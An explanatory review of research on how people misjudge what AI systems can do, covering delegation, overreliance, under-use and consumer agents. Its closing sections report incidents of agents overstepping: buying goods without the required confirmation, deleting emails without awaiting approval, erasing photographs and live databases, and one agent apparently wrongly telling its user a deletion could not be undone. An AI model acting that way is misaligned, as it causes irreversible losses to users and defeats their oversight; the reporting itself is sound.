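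These figures come from groups of only 59 and 58 people. An earlier experiment with larger groups, of 150 and 159, showed the same drop in all-AI choices but no increase in the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux think that many of those participants had misjudged which set was harder for people, so they labelled the sets "grade school" and "high school" and ran the experiment again. Giving everything to the AI was also a small mistake, losing 1.2 right answers out of 20, compared with 4.3 for giving everything to people. More than half of the Morgan group chose the best policy, so full projection can't describe most of them. A friendly name seems to strengthen the habit in some people.

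Even the label "AI" can raise expectations. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), participants clicked back and forth between two targets, sometimes believing an AI system was helping them. They expected to do better with it, but they didn't. Several wondered whether they had just had more practice. None suspected deception, even when the interviewer asked about it directly.

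### When a mistake looks unreasonable

A chatbot that resembles a person may also lose more trust when it makes a mistake that no person would make. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey replies to a parent's question with the stored answer that matches it best. Staff have checked all the answers, so when Dewey fails, it usually gives good advice about something else. A parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might get advice on where to fit the seat, or a comparison of baby food brands. Both answers are useless to the parent, but a person could conceivably make the first mistake.

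The researchers found five pairs of real conversations like these. In each pair, the parents had asked the same thing, and other parents rated the two answers equally useless but considered one misunderstanding much more reasonable. The researchers then recruited 905 people who had young children, were expecting a child or were trying for one. Everyone saw three helpful conversations and then two failures. About half the participants saw reasonable failures, and the rest saw unreasonable ones.

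Participants' estimates of how often Dewey would be right fell 80% more after the unreasonable failures than after the reasonable ones, and their trust fell 75% more. At the end, they could take a link to either Dewey or a collection of parenting articles. Of those who had seen reasonable failures, 49% chose Dewey, compared with 39% of those who had seen unreasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used Dewey, or only about 15 people and 6 people.

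It is less clear that the participants were wrong. When a person gives a bizarre answer, that is a good reason to doubt their next one. But Dewey measures the similarity of texts differently from a human reader, so a bizarre match does not necessarily mean it is worse at matching in general. Parents rated most of its answers as highly useful. Participants could not have known that from five conversations, and their suspicion might have been justified for another chatbot.

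### Expecting the system to choose as people do

For many tasks, the best answer depends on the user's preferences. A person who lets an agent book a hotel or invest some savings has to guess how it will weigh price against comfort, or risk against return. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) tested such guesses with small economic problems about risk, patience, generosity and cooperation. The researchers asked 300 people to make their own choices and then predict what GPT-4o would choose on average for a human user.

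People expected GPT-4o to choose much as people do. When they could share 100 tokens with a stranger, they gave away 27 on average and predicted that GPT-4o would give 32, but it gave 49. In a game where two players can cooperate or betray each other, 57% of people cooperated. They predicted that GPT-4o would cooperate 51% of the time, but it did so only 10% of the time. In all nine problems that people had faced themselves, the average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's.

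Individuals also expected GPT-4o to share their tastes. In the game with 100 tokens, someone who gave away 10 tokens more than average predicted that GPT-4o would give about 3.5 more. To check whether participants were repeating their earlier answers, He and colleagues included a version with 200 tokens that nobody had played. People who had been generous in the other versions predicted more generosity from GPT-4o there too.

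When 300 new participants predicted other people's choices, they projected their own tastes about as much as participants had when predicting GPT-4o's choices. Their average predictions were much more accurate, though, because people's choices resembled each other more than they resembled GPT-4o's.

He and colleagues show mathematically that such a user can be worse off with a better AI system. Suppose a user should delegate a decision only if the system's choices are less than 1 unit away from what people want, but the user sees only half of any difference. A system that is 2.1 units off seems to be 1.05 units off, so the user correctly decides alone. A later version is 1.9 units off, which looks like 0.95, so the user starts delegating even though the system still chooses badly for them. Vafa and colleagues' second model, the one with a gap in its calculus, causes a similar problem, since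 in both cases the improvement leads the user to trust the system too soon.

GPT-4o had to answer without reasoning first or knowing anything about the user, and newer models may choose differently. He et al. still expect people to project their own tastes onto AI, because people with different tastes expect different answers to the same prompt, and those expectations can't all be right. Such guesses might be more accurate with an assistant that remembers its user's earlier choices.

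People may also fail to notice how badly they predict an AI system. In *Human control redressed* by Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023), 119 students played a game in which they landed a spaceship between two flags. They then watched the first part of other landings, some by people and some by an AI program, and guessed whether each would succeed. They were right about 70% of successful landings by people and 62% of those by the program. For failed landings, the figures were 66% and 54%. Yet the students thought they had predicted people and the program equally well. The program had developed its own method of touching down outside the flags and sliding across the ground into place. Results were similar when the researchers did not tell students who was flying, so the unfamiliar method seems to explain the gap, rather than prejudice about AI.

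### What students believed about a built-in assistant

When an AI system is part of another product, people have something else to compare it with. For *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 students use Microsoft's Copilot assistant in the Edge web browser. The students talked through what they were doing as they looked up the health effects of a cooking ingredient and planned a day in a city.

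Almost all of these users had a method for writing prompts, but the methods conflicted. Some wrote as much as possible because they believed that a detailed prompt gets a detailed answer. Others kept prompts short because they believed that the assistant misses details in long ones, and some wrote as they would to a person. They had picked up these ideas by trial and error, from friends and from social media, and none mentioned using advice from the companies that make such assistants. When Copilot gave a poor answer, they often blamed their own wording. Users who blame their wording for a failure will learn little from it about what the system can't do.

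Most students thought of Copilot as a search engine that summarises its results. This is roughly right, because it searches the web and writes its answer from what it finds. But the comparison led some of them to assume that a link beside a claim supported it, and the link alone was often enough for them. One student asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme and assumed that one link went to a health service page. It went to a site about how to talk to people in distress, which uses "Sage and Thyme" as a memory aid. She noticed only because the interviewer asked what the page was about.

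The students knew that such systems make things up and said they would check anything important. Many would have used a search engine, the same kind of source they thought Copilot had used. A search can still expose an invented claim, but it won't help much if the error comes from the web pages themselves.

The participants were a small group, mostly young women at one university, using a system based on GPT-4, so we can't tell from them how common these beliefs are.

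### Does experience correct expectations?

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested how much people learn about what an AI system does well by using it under good conditions. Each of 240 people used one simulated assistant for three tasks, in random order. The researchers fixed its accuracy at 30% for finding grammar errors, 60% for planning a trip and 90% for questions about pictures. Each task had ten rounds. In each round, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer, saw the correct answer, and estimated the chance that the assistant would be right next time.

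Participants changed their estimates in the right direction but too slowly. Before each task, Biswas and colleagues asked them what they would believe after one right or one wrong answer, and used the replies to calculate how far their estimates should move. The estimates moved about half that far. For example, someone who started at 70%, and whose replies implied a fall to 63% after one error, would typically fall only to about 66%.

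Beliefs also carried over between tasks. Someone who finished one task 10 points more confident in the assistant began the next about 3 or 4 points more confident. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as a mistake because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict for real systems, whose abilities do carry over to some extent, so ten rounds with an assistant should teach people something about it. In this experiment the carry-over misled people because the researchers had set the assistant's accuracy on each task separately. People are likely to make the same error when they use a single chat window for both writing and planning, and the system is good at only the first.

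Participants who knew more about AI started with slightly higher expectations. Experience did not clearly help in He and colleagues' study either, where people who used AI tools more did not predict GPT-4o's choices any better. That is a weak test, though, because ordinary chatbot use doesn't show people how a chatbot would divide tokens with a stranger. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) reports a more hopeful result. Whether the system's errors fell on easy or hard tasks mattered mainly for people who rarely read or watch anything about AI. People who follow the subject may already expect AI systems to fail at easy things. This result comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs a proper test.

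Outside the laboratory, people seldom learn the correct answer every time they use an AI system. A tourist will discover that a chatbot's plan included a closed museum, but someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together may never learn that the answer was wrong. The benefits are also hard to judge. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people predicted quite accurately how long a task would take them alone, but overestimated how much time and effort AI would save.

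People may also judge a system by how the conversation felt. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) compared users' opinions of a language model before and after they worked with it on three tasks. Their performance on the tasks did not predict whether their opinions improved, but the degree to which the model had met their expectations did. A one-standard-deviation rise in that measure went with a rise of about half a standard deviation in their ratings. Some of that link is unsurprising, because people who say a model met their expectations will probably also rate it well. It is more worrying that users who got poor work from the model were no more likely to think less of it.

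## How do wrong guesses lead to overreliance, under-use and harmful use?

Wrong expectations about automatic equipment caused accidents long before chatbots existed. In 1995 the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned and the crew did not step in, so the ship drifted off course for about a day and ran aground.

Parasuraman and Riley call such overreliance "misuse" and under-use "disuse", and they say false alarms are a common cause of disuse. They also define "use", in which an operator chooses to switch automation on or off, and "abuse", in which designers and managers automate a job without considering how well people will do the remaining part. A manager who leaves a worker only the job of watching a screen for rare errors makes overreliance likely.

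False alarms can lead people to ignore even a very sensitive alarm. Suppose a fault occurs on one flight in 10,000, and an alarm detects every fault but also goes off on 1% of normal flights. Pilots will hear about 100 false alarms for each real one. They are right that any given alarm is probably false, but if they switch the system off, they will miss the real fault.

None of the four terms covers deliberate harm, for which "malicious use" is the clearest name.

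Overreliance and under-use can both come from misjudging how useful the automatic and manual options are, according to *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002). The paper also mentions people who don't notice that they have a choice. That is an easy mistake with a taskable system, since someone who has only asked a chatbot for recipes may not know it can also sort a spreadsheet.

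### From one success to an unchecked error

A person who has seen a system do one task well may expect it to do another well, and so not check the result. Lawyers who file invented citations are the best-documented example. In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). One of the lawyers told the court that he had not thought ChatGPT could invent cases.

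His assumption would have been reasonable about a colleague. A person who can write a competent legal argument has usually looked up the cases it cites, but a language model can write one without looking anything up. The lawyers could have found the error by searching for the case names.

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded what people do when they miss such errors. They planted plausible false information in a chatbot's answers and gave 77 people three tasks: ranking items by their importance for survival, summarising an article and planning a trip. A browser extension logged every click, scroll and keystroke. They measured overreliance by how much of the false information ended up in people's final answers.

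People who kept most of the chatbot's false information out of their work tended to read the task carefully before they began and to edit what they pasted. People who let more of it through often skipped the reading, copied whole sections and kept going back to the chatbot's answers. Some hesitated over a false claim, asked the chatbot about it and then accepted it. Asking the same system again is a poor check because the second answer may repeat the mistake. The study can't show that these habits caused the errors, and its instructions encouraged reliance. Participants had to use the chatbot, and the researchers set the time limits so that they would need it.

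Invented citations are now common enough that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about material that AI systems made up. It held 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334 cases, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Most involve people who represented themselves, but Hicks puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800. In a sample of 114 cases examined at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, the lawyers overwhelmingly worked alone or in small firms.

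New cases have fallen from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools. He also told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. But the database covers only cases in which a court dealt with the problem, and Charlotin notes in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the total number of fake citations must be larger.

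Overreliance can also persist when models invent fewer cases. Hicks describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped good arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that courts had since set aside. A lawyer who has learned to check only that each case exists will miss these errors.

### Consultants with GPT-4

The best-known experiment on this problem is now dated, because it used GPT-4 as it was in April 2023. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) studied 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About half worked on 18 small tasks for launching a new shoe, such as proposing ideas and writing a press release. GPT-4 did these tasks well. The other half advised a company on which of its brands had the most growth potential, using a spreadsheet and interview notes.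 The spreadsheet seemed complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer. The researchers designed this case so that GPT-4 would go wrong if someone simply pasted in the material.

Each half contained three groups: one without AI, one with GPT-4, and one with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. These are the results for the brand case:

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and introduction |
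|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Rating for coherence, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The consultants with GPT-4 worked faster and were wrong more often than those without it. The group with the introduction did worst, although its difference from the other GPT-4 group could be due to chance. Most consultants with GPT-4 still chose the right brand, so they can't all have copied its answer.

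Other consultants and business students rated the recommendations for coherence without knowing which brand was right. Recommendations for the wrong brand scored about one and a half points higher when written with GPT-4 than when written without it. A manager who judged the advice by how well it was argued would therefore have had less warning that it was wrong.

No consultant did both the shoe tasks and the brand case, so the experiment does not show whether seeing GPT-4 do well on the shoe tasks would have made consultants trust it more on the brand case. The experiment also included only one case of this kind, which the researchers chose for its difficulty, so the drop in accuracy is not an estimate of how often AI misleads consultants.

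Dell'Acqua and colleagues first released their results in September 2023, and their phrase "jagged frontier" became a popular name for the uneven boundary between what AI systems can and can't do. They point out that any given task may move inside the frontier when a new model comes out, and the brand case may well have done so by now. Consultants would then be right to rely on AI for it, but they would still have to find out which tasks remain outside.

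### Developers who thought they were faster

People can also overrely on a system without accepting any wrong answers, if using it takes more time than it saves. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found this in a trial with 16 experienced programmers, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The programmers listed real tasks from software projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each of 246 tasks, the researchers randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

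The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, jobs took 19% longer with AI. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine-learning researchers 38%.

Other programmers usually reviewed the code before it went into the project, so the main harm was lost time. The programmers could work without AI even on jobs where the researchers allowed it, but they had no reason to stop using it because they thought it was helping.

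The slowdown itself is probably out of date. In February, METR (2026) published early results from a second trial, with 57 programmers and more than 800 jobs. AI now seemed to reduce the time jobs took by 18% among ten programmers from the first trial, and by 4% among 47 new ones. Both estimates are uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. They are also probably too low, since many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back jobs they did not want to do without it. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR thinks that AI probably does speed up such programmers now, but can't say by how much.

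It is less clear whether people have become better at judging the gain. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the typical respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but the survey had no measured times to check this against. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work, perhaps because they knew how wrong the programmers in the first trial had been.

### Counting incidents

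Experiments like these do not show how often overreliance does harm in ordinary life. Ibrahim and colleagues tried to estimate this from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. They defined overreliance as relying on an AI system without adequate checking or supervision, and used three language models to classify 1,339 incidents from 2015 to 2025 by their titles and descriptions. All three models classified 147 of the incidents, or 11%, as involving overreliance.

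One of the researchers then judged 100 of the incidents without seeing the models' answers. The models had flagged 37 of these, and the researcher agreed on 26 of those. The researcher also found 11 cases of overreliance among the 63 incidents the models had not flagged. If the same rates held for the whole database, it would contain roughly 300 cases, about twice the published count. That estimate is shaky because it depends on one person's judgement and because the paper describes the sample as half flagged and half unflagged, not 37 and 63.

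The larger problem is that the database contains only what somebody noticed and reported. Nobody knows how many times people relied on AI systems over the same years, so we can't calculate the risk per use from the count. We also can't use it to judge whether the risk is growing, because more people use AI now than in 2015. Ibrahim and colleagues offer the labels only as a description of trends, and say that stronger claims would need more checking by people.

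### Under-use

Under-use hardly appears in such records. If a doctor stops using a system that would have caught a disease, the patient's file will show a missed diagnosis but not that the system went unused.

Most of the evidence comes from experiments on what psychologists call algorithm aversion. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) describes several. Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people became reluctant to use an algorithm after watching it make forecasts, even if they had seen it do better than a human forecaster. Castelo and colleagues found in 2019 that people discount an algorithm's advice on tasks that seem to need human judgement, often even when the algorithm does them better. In a 2023 experiment by Filiz and colleagues, 71% of people chose an algorithm's guidance when the stakes were low, but only 51% did when they were high.

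One mistake by a taskable system can cause more under-use than a mistake by one of those single-purpose algorithms, because a person who sees it may stop using the system altogether. An absurd mistake is especially likely to have this effect, as it did with the parents who turned away from a generally useful chatbot after seeing it badly misunderstand two questions.

A consultant who saw GPT-4 fail on the brand case and refused to use it again would have lost the benefits it brought on the other tasks. On the shoe launch, graders gave the consultants without AI an average of 4.4 out of 10, compared with 5.7 and 5.9 for the two groups with GPT-4. The consultants without AI also completed 82% of their tasks, while the groups with GPT-4 completed more than 90%. The consultants who had done worst on an earlier test gained the most from GPT-4.

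Surveys suggest that many workers avoid AI, but they don't show how often this is a mistake. Qi and Wang cite a 2026 report by WalkMe, a company that sells software to help staff use new tools. In that report, 54% of workers said they had bypassed AI and done a task by hand in the past month, and another 33% had not used AI at all. AI would surely have done some of those tasks badly, and WalkMe has an interest in finding that workers need help.

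Avoiding a system can be the right decision for someone who can't tell which tasks it does well. Suppose a right answer gains the user 1, a wrong answer loses 50, and the system is right 99.9% of the time on half of the user's tasks and 90% on the other half. If the user can't tell which tasks are which, using the system loses them about 1.6 per task on average, so they are better off avoiding it. If they could tell, they could use it only on the safer half and gain an average of about 0.95 per task.

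Under-use may also last longer than overreliance, because people who stop using a system no longer see its results and are unlikely to notice when a new version is better.

### When a better system gives worse results

Qi and Wang built a mathematical model of how a worker's beliefs affect what the worker and an AI system achieve together. The worker sets up a project, the system attempts it, and the worker then spends some time reviewing and correcting the result. The worker can't tell whether the system has succeeded without a review, so every project gets the same amount of time. The chance that a project succeeds is:

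*p* = 1 − e^(−α*s* − *t*)

Here *s* is the scale of the system, which is higher for larger and more expensive models, and *t* is the time spent on review. The number α describes how well scale turns into success on this kind of task. With no review, the chance of success is 1 − e^(−α*s*), which is the system's own success rate. If each project takes a time *t*₀ to set up and the worker has *C* hours in total, the expected number of successful projects is:

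*R* = *p* × *C* / (*t* + *t*₀)

More review makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. The best review time *t* satisfies *t* + *t*₀ + 1 = e^(α*s* + *t*), or is zero if the system is good enough. Workers usually know which model they are using, so Qi and Wang assume they know *s*. But α differs from task to task, so workers may misjudge it and choose the wrong review time.

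For example, suppose a worker has 100 hours and each project takes one hour to set up. The table compares working without AI, with a system that succeeds on 18% of projects by itself, and with one that succeeds on 29%. The overconfident worker thinks α is twice its real value, and the underconfident worker thinks it is half.

| Successful projects in 100 hours | No AI | 18% system | 29% system |
|---|---|---|---|
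| Accurate worker | 31.8 | 35.1 | 38.2 |
| Overconfident worker | 31.8 | 33.8 | 29.3 |
| Underconfident worker | 31.8 | 34.9 | 37.6 |

The overconfident worker does worse with the better system than with the weaker one, and worse than with no AI at all. They believe the better system succeeds half the time, and at that rate a review would not be worth the time it takes, so they stop reviewing. A worker who judged the system accurately would spend 37 minutes reviewing each project. The underconfident worker reviews for too long but still benefits from the improvement.

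The reversal occurs only over a certain range. If the system actually succeeded half the time, the accurate worker would stop reviewing too, and both would complete 50 projects. The delegation result from He and colleagues has a similar cause, but there the user misjudges whether to hand over a decision, while the worker in Qi and Wang's model always uses the system and misjudges how much to check it.

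In the model, a failed project is worth nothing but does no harm. This is why skipping review can be the best choice even for a system that fails half the time, which would be bad advice for a lawyer. When the overconfident worker moves to the better system, failed projects rise from about 32 to 71. If each failure did some damage, the move would be much worse than the table shows.

Employers may see these errors differently from their staff. An employer pays for the AI on every project, so it may prefer fewer projects with more care spent on each. Qi and Wang show that an underconfident worker can sometimes increase the employer's profit. They also mention the payments company Klarna, which announced that its chatbot could do the work of hundreds of customer-service agents and later brought people back.

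The reversal in the table is a theoretical prediction that no experiment has yet shown. Testing it would require giving the same people a weaker system and then a better one. The theory's central assumption is plausible, since the consultants with GPT-4 did spend less time on the brand case. But the theory also assumes that the worker's error stays the same size when the system improves, and people might learn from the extra failures.

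### When the user means harm

Some people want to use a system to do harm, and its maker can't list all their requests in advance, just as it can't list all the useful ones. The maker can forbid whole subjects, but many requests have both good and bad uses. A question about how banks confirm a caller's identity might come from a new employee, a worried customer or a fraudster. If all three use the same words, the system can't give the honest users a useful answer without also giving it to the fraudster.

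A malicious novice also has to guess what the system can do. They may believe a confident but wrong answer and waste months on a plan that could never work, or they may never ask for something the system could have provided. Wrong guesses therefore offer some accidental protection against harmful use. This protection is weakest for tasks that are easy to repeat and check. Someone who sends fraudulent messages, for example, can try many versions and keep the ones that people answer, without knowing beforehand which will work. The protection is also weaker against experts, who can recognise and correct bad answers.

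People who try to prevent such harm also have to guess what a model can do. They often know how well it answers written questions about a dangerous subject, and must estimate from that how much it would help someone carry out the work in practice. A model might explain a laboratory procedure perfectly and still be of little help to a beginner who can't tell why their attempt failed.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory, some with help from mid-2025 AI models. The help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. Anyone who had predicted a large benefit from the models' knowledge of biology would have been wrong about these people and these tasks.

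A trial of this size can miss a modest effect, so the help may still have had some value. The results may not apply to people with more training. They also may not apply to novices using current models, because stronger models were already in use by the time the results came out.

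## What happens when the system acts for the user and not only answers?

When an AI system only answers, its user can catch a mistake before it does any harm, but an agent may already have acted on it. Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at *The Washington Post*, had both experiences in February 2025 while testing Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser for its user. In his account, which the NZ Herald reprinted, he asked Operator to find him a cheaper internet plan, and it reported one for $13 a month. That seemed too low, so he checked the web page and saw that the plan cost $13 less than the $68 he was paying. Operator had missed a minus sign, but the mistake cost him nothing. When he asked it to find cheap eggs, however, it bought a dozen and spent $31.

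### Why acting is different

Most requests leave something out. "Sort out my inbox" might mean labelling messages, archiving them or deleting them. If a chatbot guesses wrong, the user gets a useless suggestion and rewords the request. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, point out that the same vague request can lead an agent to take a long series of actions, some irreversible, before the user notices the misunderstanding.

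Errors also build up over a long task. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from an error. Its chance of finishing a task of *n* steps correctly is 0.99ⁿ, which is 90% for 10 steps, 61% for 50 and 37% for 100. Real agents do better when they notice and repair errors, such as a page that fails to load. An early misunderstanding is harder to repair because the later steps may all be consistent with it.

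The damage an agent can do depends on its access as well as its task. In April 2026, a coding agent working for PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, sent a single command to the company's cloud provider. The command deleted the live database and its backups. The founder, Crane, said the deletion took nine seconds. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the company's service was down for 30 hours.

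Someone who doesn't know whether a chatbot can write a good letter can ask for one and read it. An agent's user often has to decide whether to rely on it before it acts, and has to predict both what it will do along the way and what it will produce.

### First encounters with Operator and Manus

Shome and colleagues first collected 102 products that companies marketed to consumers as AI agents, and sorted the advertised uses into three groups. "Orchestration" means operating other software for the user, "creation" means making things such as slides or websites, and "insight" means finding and analysing information. Many products fell into more than one group. While 98 were advertised as finding information, only 36 were advertised as automating work and 18 as operating software or carrying out commands directly. The list includes Netflix, for its recommendations. Buyers can therefore learn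 little from the word "agent" about whether a product will act or only answer.

The researchers then watched 31 people use two products that do act, Operator and a similar agent, Manus. Most participants often used chatbots, but none had used an agent before. Each did two 20-minute tasks while talking through what they were doing. The possible tasks were planning a three-day holiday with flights and accommodation, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on education, health or a career.

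Participants generally completed the tasks but ran into problems, which Shome and colleagues group into five barriers. The agents did not behave as people expected, acted as if people already trusted them, did not adapt to different ways of working, communicated too much and judged their own progress badly.

Participants met the first barrier before the agents had done anything. They didn't know how much work a prompt would set off, so they hesitated to send one, which Shome and colleagues call "prompt gambling". Some typed only the first step, meaning to give the rest later, and the agent treated that step as the whole job. Others tried to cover everything in one long prompt. The students who used Copilot had equally conflicting methods, but a bad prompt wastes more time with an agent, which can work on the wrong thing for several minutes. Some surprises were pleasant, as when one man expected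 to supply the material for his slides and the agent did the research itself.

Operator couldn't make slides by itself, so it opened Google Slides and asked the user to "Take Over" its browser and log in. One user thought this was a request to make the slides and complained, "You're throwing the job back at me." The button's label makes sense only to someone who knows that the agent works in its own browser, can't log in alone and will continue afterwards.

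Other participants understood the request but didn't want to comply, including one who would not give an agent his Google account details. Participants also trusted agents less when they failed to ask questions. A man planning a holiday noticed that the agent had never asked whether he wanted one bed or two. Another participant asked for a talk about bats and got little more than a series of photographs, which would have suited an expert on bats but not him.

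People also differed in how closely they wanted to follow the work. Manus shows a detailed log of its actions, which one participant found overwhelming, while others wanted regular updates. Several wanted a way to pause or stop an agent. Manus accepts new instructions while it works, but some people feared that sending one would make it lose its progress.

Fourteen of the 31 participants encountered at least one operational error. For example, websites sometimes detected a bot and blocked Operator, which then usually froze without an error message. Some participants did not realise that anything had failed, while others blamed the website, their computer's security settings or themselves, much as the Copilot users had blamed their own wording.

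### High scores for agents that people found confusing

After each task, participants filled in the System Usability Scale, a standard set of ten questions that gives a score from 0 to 100. An average product scores about 68. The agents' average scores were higher on every task:

| Task | Operator | Manus |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a holiday | 88.8 | 78.0 |
| Spending $2,000 | 84.2 | 71.2 |
| Making slides | 69.8 | 90.6 |

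Each figure comes from only 9 to 13 people, so the differences between the agents are not very informative. The high scores are more surprising. Shome and colleagues think both the scores and the barriers are genuine. People saw real value in the agents, and using one for the first time may have impressed them. The researchers expect the barriers to matter more with repeated use and harder tasks.

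The scale also measures how easy a product seems to use, not whether the user could have predicted what it did. A person who blames a frozen screen on their own computer has no reason to give the agent a lower score. Mistakes had no consequences for the participants, because nobody was going on the holiday or spending the $2,000.

The researchers chose tasks that they knew the agents could do, so the study doesn't measure how often agents fail in ordinary use. It also had no comparison group using a chatbot, so we can't tell how much of the trouble arose because the agents could act. Users surely hesitate over prompts with chatbots too. The products date from 2025, and OpenAI has since merged Operator into ChatGPT. Freezing may be rarer now, but any agent that works in a user's accounts still needs access to them, so confusion about logins will probably last longer.

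### Eggs, emails and photographs

In real use, mistakes can cost the user money. Fowler had asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered, and he thought he was asking only for research. Operator needed his logins for grocery delivery services to do the search, and he supplied them without thinking about the credit cards saved there. It found eggs for $5.99 from a seller with a $20 minimum order, then moved on to Instacart, another delivery service, and Fowler left his computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him to a purchase. The eggs cost $13.19, and fees and a tip brought the total to $31.43.

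Fowler could have prevented this if he had realised that a login for searching also let Operator pay. But he had some reason to feel safe, because OpenAI had designed Operator to ask for confirmation before any purchase. Operator didn't ask, and OpenAI admitted that its safeguards had fallen short. According to AARP, an American organisation for older people, OpenAI later said that ChatGPT's agent mode would ask permission before making a purchase or sending an email.

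In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, lost hundreds of emails to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. She had tried it for weeks on a "toy inbox", where it followed her instruction to suggest which messages to archive or delete and wait for her approval. She then gave it access to her real inbox with the same instruction, and it began deleting messages without waiting for her approval. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* recounts that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

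Yue blamed "compaction". A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session gets too long, the agent's software shortens the earlier part to make room. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger this, and she believed the shortened text no longer contained her instruction to wait. She wasn't sure this was the whole explanation, because she might also have missed a stored instruction for OpenClaw to be proactive.

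Yue needed to know that an instruction can influence an agent only while it is in the text the model receives. Her weeks of testing had not shown her this, because the toy inbox was too small for the instruction to drop out. If OpenClaw had been able to read her mail but not delete it, losing the instruction could not have led to deleted messages.

Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, had less reason to expect trouble. He asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works with files on a user's computer, to organise his wife's desktop and delete temporary Office files. Anthropic's *Organize files by what's in them* suggests using Cowork to organise a desktop once the user has granted access to the files. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441*, Davidov alleged that Cowork instead deleted a folder with about 15 years of family photographs.

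Futurism quotes a message in which Claude said its script had run a delete command on the photo folder, mistaking it for a separate, empty one. That may be correct, but models can also give plausible explanations that are wrong. The command bypassed the computer's Trash folder, where the couple could have recovered the files easily, and standard recovery tools failed. Apple's support staff helped them restore the photographs through its iCloud storage service, according to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*. Many people who know they can retrieve a file from the Trash don't know that an agent can delete files without putting them there.

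An error can also do more harm when the user doesn't know what the system can do. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during a "code freeze", a period when nobody should change the software (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*). The user, Jason Lemkin, seemed to believe the agent when it said it could not undo the deletion. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation described a way to restore a project, including its database, to an earlier state.

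### Bad predictions and plain malfunctions

In some of these cases, the user didn't know something about how the product normally works. Logging in to an account can give the system access to saved credit cards, and a delete command can skip the Trash. A user who knew this could have logged in to an account with no saved card, or copied the photographs first.

In other cases, the product did something its maker did not intend. Operator should have asked before buying the eggs, and Cowork should not have deleted the photographs. Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, encountered an even clearer malfunction, which no description of what OpenClaw can do would have led him to expect. He had been using OpenClaw to send himself a daily news digest, and then gave it access to his iMessage account. It sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and also messaged random contacts, according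 to The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026).

OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told reporters that the project is for "tech savvy people" who understand the risks of language models. Both Boyd and Yue seem to fit that description, so technical knowledge alone is not enough protection.

The distinction is not always sharp. Compaction is a normal part of how such agents work, but nobody intended it to remove Yue's instruction. Users can also plan for malfunctions that they cannot predict individually. Suppose an agent fails to ask for confirmation on one task in 100, and a user gives it five such tasks a week. It will probably skip a confirmation at least once within 14 weeks. The user can't know which task it will be, but can limit in advance how much money the agent can spend.

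Such reports continued in the autumn of 2026. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes how Claude Code, a coding agent, allegedly deleted a developer's files. In Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server reportedly erased a finished season. Like the incident counts, these stories do not show how likely such a loss is.

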